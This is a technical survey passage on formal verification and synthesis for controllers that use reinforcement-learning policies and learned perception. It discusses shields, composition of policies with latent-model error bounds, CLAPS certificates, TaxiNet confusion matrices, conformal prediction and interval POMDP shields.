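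Avni and colleagues applied the method to learned traffic-light controllers in several road networks. They report that the shields prevented liveness bugs and improved performance when traffic was changing or was unlike the traffic in training. The shields also added features, such as priority for emergency vehicles, without any retraining.

Quantitative shields work with any controller that issues commands, whereas STARs uses the probabilities a policy assigns to its actions. A quantitative shield can weigh a long queue against a short one, which a template for "infinitely often" cannot express. However, it needs a stochastic model of the plant, including probabilities that STARs does not need. Its balance between the policy and the requirement is also fixed when it is built, while γ in STARs can change during operation. Templates are safer for a requirement that must hold unconditionally,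 because a low γ delays progress but never prevents it. A cost function describes congestion or fuel use more naturally, because no single event counts as success. No experiment has compared the two methods directly, so it is not known which interferes less for the same performance.

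## Building a controller from learned policies

A shield corrects one policy while it runs. Synthesis can also produce a planner, a program that decides when to run each of several trained policies. The hospital robot might have one policy for crossing the hall, another for leaving a ward by its east door and a third for docking at a charger. Each is much easier to train than a single network for a whole day of deliveries, because a short task gives frequent feedback.

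As before, the solver uses a simpler approximation of each network, and the value of the guarantee depends on whether anyone can bound the approximation's error.

### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree tests simple conditions on the state, one after another, until it reaches a leaf that gives the action to take. In *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020) extract such trees from policies trained by deep Q-learning. They call the trained network the wizard and the tree the magic book.

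Their running example is a taxi on a square grid. Each passenger it collects reappears at a random place, and the network learns to collect as many as possible in a given time. To extract the tree, they let the network drive the taxi, record each state with the action the network chose, and fit a tree to these pairs with standard software. They also use forests, in which many trees vote on the action. The extraction relies on the assumption that a large network is redundant enough for a small model to capture most of what it learned.

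A decision tree is easier for a solver to handle than a neural network because each leaf corresponds to a short list of conditions. All states that meet those conditions get the same action, so the solver can treat them together.

Suppose the taxi must also visit a gas station every t steps, a requirement that was not part of training. In the game, the environment reveals the state, and the tree suggests an action. The controller can choose a different action, but it receives a reward whenever it follows the suggestion. The solver looks for a strategy that meets the requirement in every play and collects as much reward as possible. The resulting controller mostly drives the taxi as the network would, but deviates when the taxi has to refuel.

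The finished controller does not need the network, so on hardware where evaluating a network is slow, it has an advantage over a shield. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also report that their controller can get past an obstacle that was absent in training, and they argue that a shield could not. Their argument is convincing for a shield that enforces only safety, which can keep the taxi from hitting the obstacle but may leave it stuck. It is less convincing for shields that also enforce progress.

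### What the tree proves about the network

The proof for the taxi does not depend on the tree's accuracy. The solver checks the refuelling requirement against the model of the taxi and the grid, including every random outcome with positive probability, and the tree affects only the reward. If the tree is poor, the taxi serves fewer passengers but still reaches the gas station.

Accuracy matters more in a second application, where a bus must travel between two stations without hitting a taxi that somebody else controls. Like the cart on the hospital floor, an unrestricted taxi could block the way forever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore assume that the taxi follows an extracted tree. This removes some of the environment's moves and lets the bus win. But if the real taxi runs the original network, it may depart from the tree in some state and take an edge missing from the game,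 in which case the proof no longer covers it.

A third application is searching for faults in the network. Bounded model checking looks for a run of limited length with a given property, such as a loop in which the taxi never collects anyone. It can also find merely suspicious behaviour, such as the taxi driving past the nearest passenger to fetch another. The solver Z3 found thousands of such runs within minutes when using the tree, but failed even on very modest problems when using the network.

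Every run found this way is a run of the tree, so Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replay it with the network. Many runs are the same for both, and each of these is a real behaviour of the network. Finding no faulty run of the tree does not prove that the network has none, because the two may act differently in some states. If they disagree in one percent of states, independently at each step, the probability that they agree throughout a run of 100 steps is only 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention a tool that searches the network directly and can prove the absence of faults up to a given length, but they doubt that it scales.

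### A map of rooms

The tree comes without any bound on how far it departs from the network. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) aim to provide such a bound for a different substitute for the network, and to extend it to a controller that combines several policies.

Their example is a robot that delivers a package in a warehouse full of forklifts and workers. Nobody can write down how the forklifts and workers all move around the robot, but it is easy to map which rooms connect. The map is a graph whose vertices are rooms and whose edges are doors. Each room contains an MDP whose probabilities are unknown, although the engineer can simulate it. Computer networks have the same structure, since the connections between routers are often known but the routing decisions are intricate. So do robot skills such as "grab a key"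 and "open a door", which depend on one another in a known way.

The method has four steps:

1. For each room and each exit, train a policy to leave by that exit without a collision.
2. During training, also learn a latent model of the room, which is an MDP small enough to analyse.
3. Compute from the latent model how well the policy does from each entrance.
4. Use these numbers to solve an MDP over the map. The solution is the planner.

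Each time the robot enters a room, the planner selects an exit. The policy for that exit then runs until the robot leaves the room.

Dividing the task also makes training feasible. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant room almost never gets there by trial and error. In a grid world with nine rooms and eleven moving adversaries, an improved deep Q-network struggled to learn the whole task, even with extra rewards for partial progress, while training room by room succeeded. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides tasks similarly, but it often learns both levels of the hierarchy at once and generally provides no guarantee.

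### A latent model learned with the policy

The latent model consists of finitely many latent states, transition probabilities P̄ between them, and a map φ that assigns a latent state φ(s) to each real state s. The map is a neural network, so it can take camera images as input. The policy receives only the latent state φ(s).

Earlier methods trained a policy and then distilled it into a smaller one. WAE-DQN, the training procedure of Delgrange and colleagues, avoids the distillation stage. At every step, the robot computes φ(s), chooses an action, and stores the resulting transition in memory. The procedure then uses stored transitions, first to adjust φ and P̄ so that the latent model predicts what happens next, and then to improve the policy by deep Q-learning. To keep training stable, it computes the Q-learning targets with slowly changing copies of both φ and the policy's network.

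The same policy runs in the latent model and in the real room, whereas an extracted tree only imitates the original policy. The model and the room can therefore differ only in how the state changes after an action. Because the latent model is finite, standard algorithms can compute exactly how well the policy does in it. One condition is that φ must map each real state to a latent state with the same exit and collision labels. Engineers can meet this condition by attaching the labels to the states beforehand.

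### From one-step errors to a bound on success

The transition loss L measures how wrong the latent model is about a single step. For a state s and an action a, there are two probability distributions over the next latent state. One results from taking the real step and applying φ, and the other is the prediction P̄. Their total variation distance is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all latent states x. If the cart blocks the hall with probability 0.8 and the model gives 0.9, the distance is 0.1. The loss L is the average of this distance over the states and actions that occur in the long run when the policy is in control. It lies between 0 and 1.

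The quantity to predict is the policy's value V(s), the average score over all runs that start in s. A run scores γⁿ if it reaches the exit after n steps without a collision, and zero otherwise. The discount factor γ is slightly below one, so V(s) is the probability of success with a deduction for slower runs. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always reaches the exit safely after 20 steps has the value 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

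Let V̄ be the same value computed in the latent model. Delgrange and colleagues use the bound

average of |V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| ≤ γL / (1 − γ),

where the average is again over the states that occur in the long run.

Running the real room and the latent model side by side shows why the formula is plausible. One can couple their random choices so that the two separate with an average probability of L at each step. After they separate, their values can differ by at most one. A separation at step t therefore contributes at most γᵗL, and summing over all steps gives γL + γ²L + γ³L + … = γL/(1 − γ).

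With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 times L, so a loss of 0.001 would guarantee that the predicted value is within about 0.1 of the true one on average. The bound is weaker for the value at the start of an episode, which is what an engineer usually wants. It is L/(1 − γ) times the average length of an episode, or 5,000 times L if episodes last 50 steps.

### Estimating the loss by sampling

Nobody can compute L directly, because the real transition probabilities are unknown. Sampling cannot estimate L itself, because L compares whole distributions, while a simulated step shows only one successor of a state and the simulation may never visit exactly that state again.

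Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on L. After each simulated step from s to s′ under an action a, they look up the probability P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), a) that the latent model assigns to that step. The estimate is one minus the average of these probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, guarantees that L is below the estimate plus ε with probability at least 1 − δ if they sample T ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) steps. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 15,000 steps are enough.

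More samples reduce ε but do not close the gap between L and the larger quantity, and this gap can be wide. Suppose an obstacle moves left or right with equal probability, and the latent model predicts exactly that. The model is perfect, so L is zero, but the estimate is 0.5 because the model gives probability one half to whichever move occurs. The estimate therefore includes randomness in the room as well as model error, and it can approach zero only if the latent model predicts nearly every step with certainty. The model cannot do this in a room full of unpredictable adversaries unless φ assigns the different outcomes to the same latent state.

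### A planner that remembers the door

The right exit from a room can depend on how the robot entered. Suppose a ward has a west and a south entrance, and the policy for the east exit takes the shortest path. From the west this path is clear, but from the south it passes a spot that beds often block. A planner that chooses exits based only on the current room has to choose the same one in both cases.

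Delgrange and colleagues prove that the planner needs to remember only the current room and the one before it. They then build a small MDP in which each state is a pair (v, u), where the robot has entered room u from room v. Choosing an exit leads to the next room with a probability equal to the policy's average value over the entry states at the door from v, and otherwise to a failure state. A three-by-three grid of rooms with doors between neighbours gives 24 such pairs plus the failure state, however large the rooms are.

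Using discounted values as probabilities works because discounts multiply along a route. If the robot leaves one room after three steps and the next after another three, the planner discounts the route by γ³ · γ³ = γ⁶, the correct discount for six steps. As a side effect, the planner can choose a faster route over a safer one. With γ = 0.99, it chooses a route that succeeds with probability 0.9 after 20 steps (value 0.74) over one that succeeds with probability 0.95 after 60 steps (value 0.52).

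Multiplication also requires that the situation on entering a room depend only on the door. The formal model assumes this by drawing the entry state from a fixed distribution for each door. A forklift that follows the robot through several rooms violates the assumption, because its distance at one door affects its distance at the next.

The planner's goal is to reach a target room, which is simpler than most temporal logic specifications. Richer requirements can often be reduced to reaching certain states by combining the map with an automaton for the formula, but Delgrange and colleagues did not test this. Adding a safety shield inside a room may invalidate the guarantees for the unshielded policy, because the shield changes how often the policy reaches its exit.

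### Entry states change when rooms are joined

The loss L averages over the states the robot visits during training. Training typically starts the robot at many positions in the room, but under the combined controller it always enters through a door, and the planner determines which doors it uses and how often. The robot therefore visits some states more often than in training and others less often.

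Suppose the latent model is entirely wrong in a strip behind the north door and perfect everywhere else. If one percent of training steps fall in the strip, L is 0.01. If the planner then always sends the robot through the north door, and a quarter of its steps fall in the strip, the average error in operation is 0.25. The measured loss is too low by a factor of 25, even though the policies and rooms are the same as in training.

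Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, an earlier version of the work, address the problem by estimating how the robot enters each room under a planner that chooses exits at random. The published version proves a general theorem. It requires that training cover every state that the robot keeps visiting under the combined controller. The value of the whole controller then differs from its prediction by at most

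(L_I + K · L_avg) / (ξ(1 − γ)).

Here L_I is the error in the learned distributions of entry states, L_avg is the average transition loss over the rooms and exits in use, and ξ is the fraction of time steps at which an episode restarts. The constant K must be large enough to compensate for the change in how often states occur. In the example with the north door, it must be at least 25.

The theorem shows that improving each room's model separately also improves the prediction for the whole building. This justifies training the policies before anyone knows the planner. However, the theorem states only that some K exists and does not give its value.

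### The experiments with rooms

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. In the grid world, adversaries patrol along walls, chase the robot or move at random, and can pass from room to room. The Doom map has eight rooms. The player receives a single frame of the game and its own speed, angle and health. Adversaries pursue and attack the player, and new ones appear about every 60 steps.

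In each environment they trained four policies, one per direction, and used them in every room. They trained the grid policies with nine rooms, then enlarged the grid to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 rooms without retraining. In Doom they raised the initial number of adversaries from 8 to 20. The observed values are averages over simulated runs.

| Environment | Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Reached the target | Predicted value | Observed value |
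|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid | 9 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid | 25 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.0078 |
| Grid | 25 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.0083 |
| Grid | 49 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | – | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The policies can be reused to some extent. With three lives, the robot reached the target in 70 percent of runs with nine rooms and in 49 percent with 25 rooms. With 49 rooms it almost always failed, even with seven lives. The risk of failure grows with the number of rooms, as it did with repeated trips through the hospital corridor. Synthesis can pick the best route for the given policies but cannot make them more reliable.

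The predictions were accurate in Doom, within about four percent of the observed value in two settings and 26 percent too high in the third. In the grid, the prediction was 43 times the observed value with nine rooms and three lives, and about 760 times with 49 rooms. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid predictions consistent with the observations, and each prediction lies between the observed value and the success rate. But this is a weak test, because the interval from 0.01 to 0.70 contains most possible predictions.

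A success rate of 0.70 and a discounted value of 0.01 are compatible only if successful runs lasted more than 400 steps on average. The predicted value of 0.434 corresponds to certain success after 83 steps. The problem therefore seems to be that the latent model greatly underestimated how long success would take, and the planner chose routes based on these estimates.

The 2025 publication added the Doom experiment but kept the grid results from the 2024 preprint, so the evidence for accurate predictions comes from a single map.

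### What the bound excludes

Delgrange and colleagues say the main advantage of their method is its formal guarantees. Their estimates of the transition loss were 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.78 for the four directions in the grid, and ranged from 0.32 to 0.48 in Doom. They computed these estimates with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and used γ = 0.99 in the synthesis.

The bound on the average gap is 0.99 × 0.48 / 0.01, or about 47.6, with the lowest grid figure and 77 with the highest. The best Doom figure gives 31.7. Values lie between 0 and 1, so they can never differ by more than 1, and these bounds rule nothing out. The bounds for the start of an episode and for the whole controller are even looser.

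At γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if the loss is below about 0.01. Even a measured loss of zero would not have been enough here, because the allowance of 0.01 for sampling error alone contributes 0.99 to the bound. More simulation would reduce this contribution, to 0.05 with about six million steps, but the measured loss will not fall far while the adversaries remain unpredictable. Lowering γ does not help much either. With a loss of 0.48, the bound drops below 1 only for γ under 0.68, at which a success after ten steps counts for about two percent of an immediate one.

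The theorems are correct, but they don't guarantee the accuracy seen in the Doom experiments, where predictions were far better than the bound required. On the grid, predictions can be wrong by a factor of 40 without violating the theorems.

For a single policy and door, direct simulation would give a much stronger guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent runs estimate any value between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, without a latent model. The latent model's advantage is that it provides a value for every latent state, so an engineer can compute new predictions when the entry states change. Simulation would need new runs, but these would take modest effort for a map with 24 pairs of rooms.

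### Dividing a required probability among policies

Delgrange and colleagues train the policies first and then find out how well they work together. In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), Neary, Verginis and colleagues start from the requirement on the whole task, such as reaching a target with probability at least 0.95, and derive from it what each policy has to achieve.

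The high-level model is a parametric MDP in which the policies' success probabilities are unknowns. A solver looks for values that satisfy the overall requirement, and each value becomes the training goal for one policy. Whenever training falls short of a goal, the solver substitutes the success rate the policy reached and computes new goals for the others.

Suppose the hospital robot must pass through three wards in a row. A success rate of 0.983 in each ward gives 0.95 overall. If the policy for the second ward stops improving at 0.97, the other two need about 0.99 each to keep the overall rate at 0.95. If they cannot reach that rate, the solver searches for a route that avoids the second ward.

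Neary and colleagues tested this on a labyrinth, with policies trained by PPO. The system avoided difficult parts of the labyrinth when their policies did not become good enough within the training budget, and it never trained policies for parts it did not need. The method of Delgrange and colleagues, by contrast, introduces the planner only after all training is complete. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, 2023) describes the same framework for policies that only partially observe the state.

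If every policy meets its own specification, the combination is guaranteed to meet the overall one. For a trained network, the engineer has to establish by testing that the policy meets its specification. In the example with three wards, 240 independent tests of each policy with no failures would support the overall figure of 0.95 with 95 percent confidence. The tests must start from the states in which the robot will actually enter each ward. Otherwise, the engineer needs a guarantee that covers every entry state.

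### Policies with proved lower bounds

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), by Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, replaces the tests with proofs. The user writes the task in SpectRL, a specification language for reinforcement learning. The method, CLAPS, translates the task into a graph in which each edge is a reach-avoid problem, where the system must get from one region to another without touching a forbidden one. For each edge it needs, CLAPS learns a neural policy and a certificate. The certificate is a function on states that, once a checker has verified it, proves a lower bound on the policy's probability of success.

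The certificates come from *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022), which tested them on three nonlinear control tasks. They hold over an unlimited number of steps and do not depend on a discount factor. Each certificate covers every state in the starting region, so its bound holds however often each one occurs. The shift in entry states therefore does not invalidate the bounds if each policy ends inside the region from which the next one starts.

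Lower bounds multiply along a path, as success rates do, so loose bounds on the edges quickly make the product useless. Five edges, each with a proved lower bound of 0.9, give a bound of only 0.59 for the path, even if the policies almost never fail in practice. CLAPS therefore derives a tighter bound than earlier work did from the same kind of certificate. It also tries to avoid certifying edges that do not matter for the overall task, because certification takes a lot of computation.

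Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS in a simulated nine-room environment with random disturbances. They report that decomposing the task was necessary and that the method solved complex specifications with formal guarantees. Unlike the bounds on the latent models, these guarantees can rule out failure rates that matter to an engineer.

CLAPS requires a model of the system's dynamics, including the distribution of the disturbances, whereas Delgrange and colleagues need only a simulator. They also point out that CLAPS requires deterministic policies and stationary obstacles, while the adversaries in their own experiments move from room to room. CLAPS could not have produced a certificate for the Doom game, because nobody has written equations for how its frames change. CLAPS does offer the stronger guarantee for a robot with known dynamics among fixed walls.

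## Controllers that rely on learned perception

A robot that finds its position with a camera and a trained network has access only to the network's estimate, which may be wrong. A solver that plans for such a robot needs a description of how the estimated state can differ from the true one.

Nobody can write this description in terms of pixels. The requirement that a car stay in its lane is clear, but a lane is hard to define by pixel brightness, as Hsieh and colleagues point out. Network verifiers do not solve the problem. They can prove that a network's output stays the same when the pixels of one image change slightly, but images of the same road at noon and at dusk differ in nearly every pixel.

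The usual approach is to treat the camera and the network as a single component that turns true states into reported states. One true state can lead to several reports because the image varies with light and weather. The relation between true and reported states can be small even if the network is large. With 15 states and 15 possible reports, it fits into a table with 225 entries. The entries can be probabilities, or they can mark which reports are possible in each state.

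### TaxiNet and its confusion matrix

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera image of 360 by 200 pixels to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses the whole control loop. It divides the distance into five classes, from far left to far right, and the heading into three. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

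A confusion matrix counts how often TaxiNet mistook one class for another on 11,108 images with known positions. The rates for the heading are as follows.

| True heading | Images | Reported as left | Reported as straight | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, TaxiNet got the heading right in 70 percent of the images and the distance in 62 percent.

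Each row of the confusion matrix describes one true heading, so its percentages stay the same if the aircraft starts to drift left more often. Percentages calculated by column would change. Of the 4,360 images that TaxiNet reported as "left", only 46 percent showed an aircraft heading left, and this share depends on how many images in the collection showed a left heading. The difference matters because a new controller changes which states the aircraft visits. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) calls this a control-based shift. The row percentages remain valid under such a shift, but not under a deployment shift, in which the rows change, for example because the lens is dirty.

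Păsăreanu and colleagues then built a simple model of the aircraft and its controller in which random reports, drawn at the measured rates, replace the camera and the network. The controller is fixed, so the model is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. The model checker PRISM computes the probability that the aircraft breaks a limit, which takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

We can work through the first two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, so it should not turn. But with the measured error rates for distance and heading, the controller turns right with probability 0.27 and left with probability 0.12. After a wrong right turn, the aircraft is right of the line and heading right. Another misreading then makes it turn right again, beyond the 35-degree limit, with probability 0.037. The chance of breaking this limit within two steps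 is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or one percent.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard. From a separate set of 5,554 images, they extracted rules that use the activity of TaxiNet's neurons to flag errors of more than one metre or five degrees. When a rule applies, the system discards the image and takes another, and it aborts after too many discards in a row. About 82 percent of the images passed, and TaxiNet got the heading right in 76 percent of these and the distance right in 66 percent. In the two-step calculation, the guard lowers the probability of an error from 1.0 to 0.4 percent.

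The model assumes that each new image passes the guard with the same probability, whether or not the previous one passed. But if glare from a low sun caused the first failure, the next image will contain the same glare, so the aircraft may have to give up more often than the model predicts. The analysis also assumes that the test images are independent samples from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.

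### Bright and dark taxiways

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) showed how much this assumption matters. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network got the heading right in 91 percent of the bright images but only 54 percent of the dark ones. They then made a separate confusion matrix for each group and calculated the probability of an error over two periods of 20 steps each.

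| Light in the two periods | Start on the line, heading straight | Start near the line | Start far to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| one matrix for all images | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The aircraft starts as described with probability at least 0.9, and the table gives the worst case over all such starts. With a single matrix for all images, the estimated risk for a good start is 0.307, which is ten times too high in bright light and far too low in the dark.

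Some misreadings do no harm, so the share of correct reports does not determine the risk. When the aircraft was left of the line and heading straight, the dark images led to the correct report 125 times and to "on the line, heading left" 765 times. With the controller of Păsăreanu and colleagues, both reports lead to a right turn, which is the correct response. The corresponding error for an aircraft on the line and heading straight causes an unnecessary turn. The dark images led to this error 621 times and to the correct report 499 times.

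Watson and colleagues combine periods by matrix multiplication. For each kind of light, a matrix A contains the probabilities of getting from one state to another in 20 steps without an error, and a vector b contains the probability of an error from each state. Two periods in a row have the matrix A₁A₂ and the error vector b₁ + A₁b₂. Calculating A and b for TaxiNet took 80 seconds, after which any sequence of periods takes little time to analyze. PRISM alone took 482 seconds for a sequence of 64 bright periods.

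The order in which the light will change is often unknown. For this case, they look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that, if it holds at the start of a period of any kind, limits the probability of an error in that period to ε. The condition must also hold again at the end of the period if no error has occurred. The probability of an error in k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever their order. In bright light alone, this works with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 0.05 for five periods. If bright and dark periods can come in any order, they prove it with ε = 0.306, which gives bounds of 0.52 for two periods and 0.84 for five. They warn that their models are too abstract for the absolute figures to be taken literally.

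The same method, applied to a simulated race car, showed that errors were more likely on left turns than on right turns, a difference that an average would have hidden. A small network estimated the car's position from laser measurements, and each type of track segment had its own matrix. From a good start, the probability of an error was 0.07 over four right turns and 0.34 over four left turns.

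Separate matrices help only if someone has identified the relevant conditions and collected images for each. Rain on the taxiway would still be a deployment shift. A second problem is that each class covers a range of positions. The class "on the line" extends 1.6 metres to either side, and an aircraft at 1.5 metres is presumably easier to misplace in the next class than one at the centre. A controller that keeps the aircraft near the edge would then change the rates in that class's row, so a control-based shift would matter after all. Watson and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the class and the lighting fully determine the probabilities of the reports.

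### How much a finite test can show

Even without any shift, measured rates are uncertain. Suppose a classifier misreads two of 100 test images of an empty corridor. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true error rates compatible with this result. At 95 percent confidence, its upper end is the rate at which two or fewer misreadings would have a probability of 2.5 percent, and its lower end is the rate at which two or more would. The interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. For k misreadings in n images, the two ends are

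BetaInv(α/2; k, n − k + 1) and BetaInv(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k),

where α is 0.05 and BetaInv(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q.

The intervals must be wider for a whole matrix, because all of them must be correct at once. Scarbro and Mangal divide the permitted probability of error among the entries. With 16 states and 16 reports there are 256 entries, so for 95 percent confidence in the matrix, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.05/256. The interval for two misreadings in 100 then runs from about 0.01 percent to 13 percent. The calculation also requires independent images, and a hundred frames from a single pass through the corridor are not independent.

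A count of zero does not prove that an error is impossible. TaxiNet did not report "right" for any of the 2,101 images with a true heading of "left", but an error rate of up to 0.18 percent is compatible with that result. When Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole control loop, they left out all transitions with a count of zero to save time. Even so, they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. When they compared the two versions on a three-step run, leaving out these transitions made little difference.

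### Which reports the controller can tolerate

A table that only marks which reports are possible in each state leads to a game without probabilities, in which the environment chooses one of the reports marked for the true state at each step. A controller that wins this game is safe however often each misreading occurs. The proof therefore still holds if the error rates change, but a single report outside the marked set invalidates it. Test images cannot establish this set with certainty, because an error that never appears in them may still be possible.

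Another approach starts from the safety requirement and works out which reports the controller can tolerate. The result is the weakest assumption on perception, meaning the system is safe exactly as long as every report satisfies it. The taxiing model of Păsăreanu and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. Their controller has three commands (left, right and straight on), each triggered by five of the 15 possible reports.

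- If the aircraft is on the line and heading straight, no command breaks a limit, so all 15 reports are acceptable.
- If it is on the line and heading left, it must not turn left, which leaves ten acceptable reports.
- If it is far to the left and heading left, only a right turn is safe, which leaves five.

At least one command keeps the aircraft within the limits from every position inside them, so the aircraft stays safe as long as each report is acceptable. The confusion matrices show how often TaxiNet violates this assumption. If errors in distance and heading are independent, as the model assumes, the probability of an unacceptable report is about 1.6 percent when the aircraft is far to the left and heading left, and 20 percent when it is far to the right and heading right. An engineer can tell from these probabilities where TaxiNet most needs better training data.

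Hsieh and colleagues obtained their sets of allowed errors for the lane-keeping network in a similar way. A program-analysis tool examined the controller's code to find which estimates would lead to an unsafe command, and an optimiser then enlarged each set as far as possible without including any of those estimates. Their assumption can be stricter than the weakest one because each set has to be centred on the network's typical estimate. They also required every step to preserve a strong safety condition, and they attribute the poor match with the real network in parts of the state space to this requirement.

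Other researchers, including Păsăreanu and Mangal, have developed general methods for deriving such assumptions. Watson and colleagues object that these methods cannot determine how safe the system is when the network breaks the assumption. This matters for TaxiNet, which sometimes breaks the assumption in one image out of five.

The controller can also be synthesised together with the sets. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, do this in a loop:

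1. Search for controller parameters that keep a simple model of the vehicle safe for every report in the current sets.
2. Run this controller with the real perception software in a detailed simulator, and search for a run that violates the requirement.
3. If there is one, change the sets so that they include the reports from that run, and start again.

The sets have to be accurate only where the controller is vulnerable. According to Ghosh and colleagues, this takes far less data than improving the network itself. They used the method for lane keeping and for automatic braking, the latter with a neural network as the perception component. The loop ends when the search in the second step finds no violation within a fixed number of attempts, so the resulting controller is well tested but not proven safe.

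### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction assigns a set of possible true states to each image. It needs labelled images that were not used to train the network. For each of these images, a score measures how badly the true state fits the network's output, for example one minus the probability that the network assigned to that state. With 999 such images and a 95 percent target for how often the set contains the true state, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score does not exceed the threshold. A shield can then permit only actions that are safe in every state in the set.

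The set contains the true state with at least 95 percent probability if the new image is exchangeable with the earlier ones, which means that all orderings of the 1,000 images are equally likely. This probability is an average over all states, so a control-based shift can break the guarantee. Suppose 90 percent of the labelled images show the hospital's hall, where the set always contains the true state, and 10 percent show the corridor, where it does so half the time. The average is 95 percent. If a controller then keeps the robot in the corridor, the probability drops to 50 percent, although the camera and the network have not changed. A deployment shift can also break the guarantee. Corrections exist for some kinds of shift, but Scarbro and Mangal point out that even these do not give the error rates for each true state.

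### Choosing actions from a history of reports

Păsăreanu and colleagues checked an existing controller. Their analysis built on DeepDECS, which Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues presented in 2022. DeepDECS synthesises controllers with safety guarantees for systems with deep-learning perception, but it does not account for uncertainty in the measured error rates.

For TaxiNet, a controller that reacts only to the latest report is a table that assigns one of three commands to each of 15 reports. There are 3¹⁵ such tables, about 14 million, so PRISM could check them all in 17 days at 0.1 seconds each. But even the best table ignores the useful information in earlier reports. For example, an aircraft that was far to the left a moment ago cannot now be far to the right, whatever the latest report is.

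The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of an MDP, a set of possible reports and, for each true state s and report o, the probability Z(o | s) that the controller receives o in s. A confusion matrix supplies these probabilities. The controller never sees s. It can, however, keep track of its belief, which is the probability of each state given all actions and reports so far. After an action a and a report o, the new belief is

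b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N,

where the sum runs over all previous states s, and N is the number that makes the new beliefs add up to one.

Suppose the hospital robot stands in front of the corridor, and the cart is parked either in the corridor or somewhere else. The classifier outputs "free" with probability 0.8 if the corridor is free and 0.3 if the cart is inside. If the robot's initial belief assigns both cases probability 0.5, one "free" output raises the probability that the corridor is free to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73. A second "free" output raises it to about 0.88.

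In a POMDP, each report depends only on the current state, so the second increase is justified only if the two errors are independent. That is doubtful when both reports come from pictures of the same badly lit corridor.

### Shields for intervals of error rates

Scarbro and Mangal allow for the uncertainty in the measured rates by replacing each probability Z(o | s) with its Clopper–Pearson interval. The result is an interval POMDP, in which the robot has a set of beliefs, one for each choice of rates within the intervals. They let the rates vary from step to step. This makes the set larger than it would be if the rates were fixed but unknown, but it lets the shield update the set at each step without storing the whole history.

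Here are the numbers from their worked example, applied to the corridor. The robot believes that the corridor is free with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The rate of "free" reports is between 0.7 and 0.9 if the corridor is free and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it is occupied. After one such report, the lowest possible belief comes from the least favourable values:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

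The most favourable values give 27/31, or about 0.87.

The method starts from an ordinary shield, built as if the controller could see the true state. For each belief in the set, it adds up the probabilities of all states in which this shield permits an action. The new shield permits the action if the total is at least a threshold β for every belief in the set. Suppose entering the corridor is safe only when it is free, and β is 0.6. After one report of "free", the total can be as low as 0.54, so the shield blocks the robot. After a second, the lowest total is 0.67, so the robot may enter.

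Computing the exact set of beliefs is impractical when there are more than two states. The set can have a complicated, non-convex shape, and the number of extreme cases to track grows exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose the set in a box, called an envelope, that records only the lowest and highest possible belief for each state. They find each new bound by solving a linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints. The belief update is not linear, so they change it in two places.

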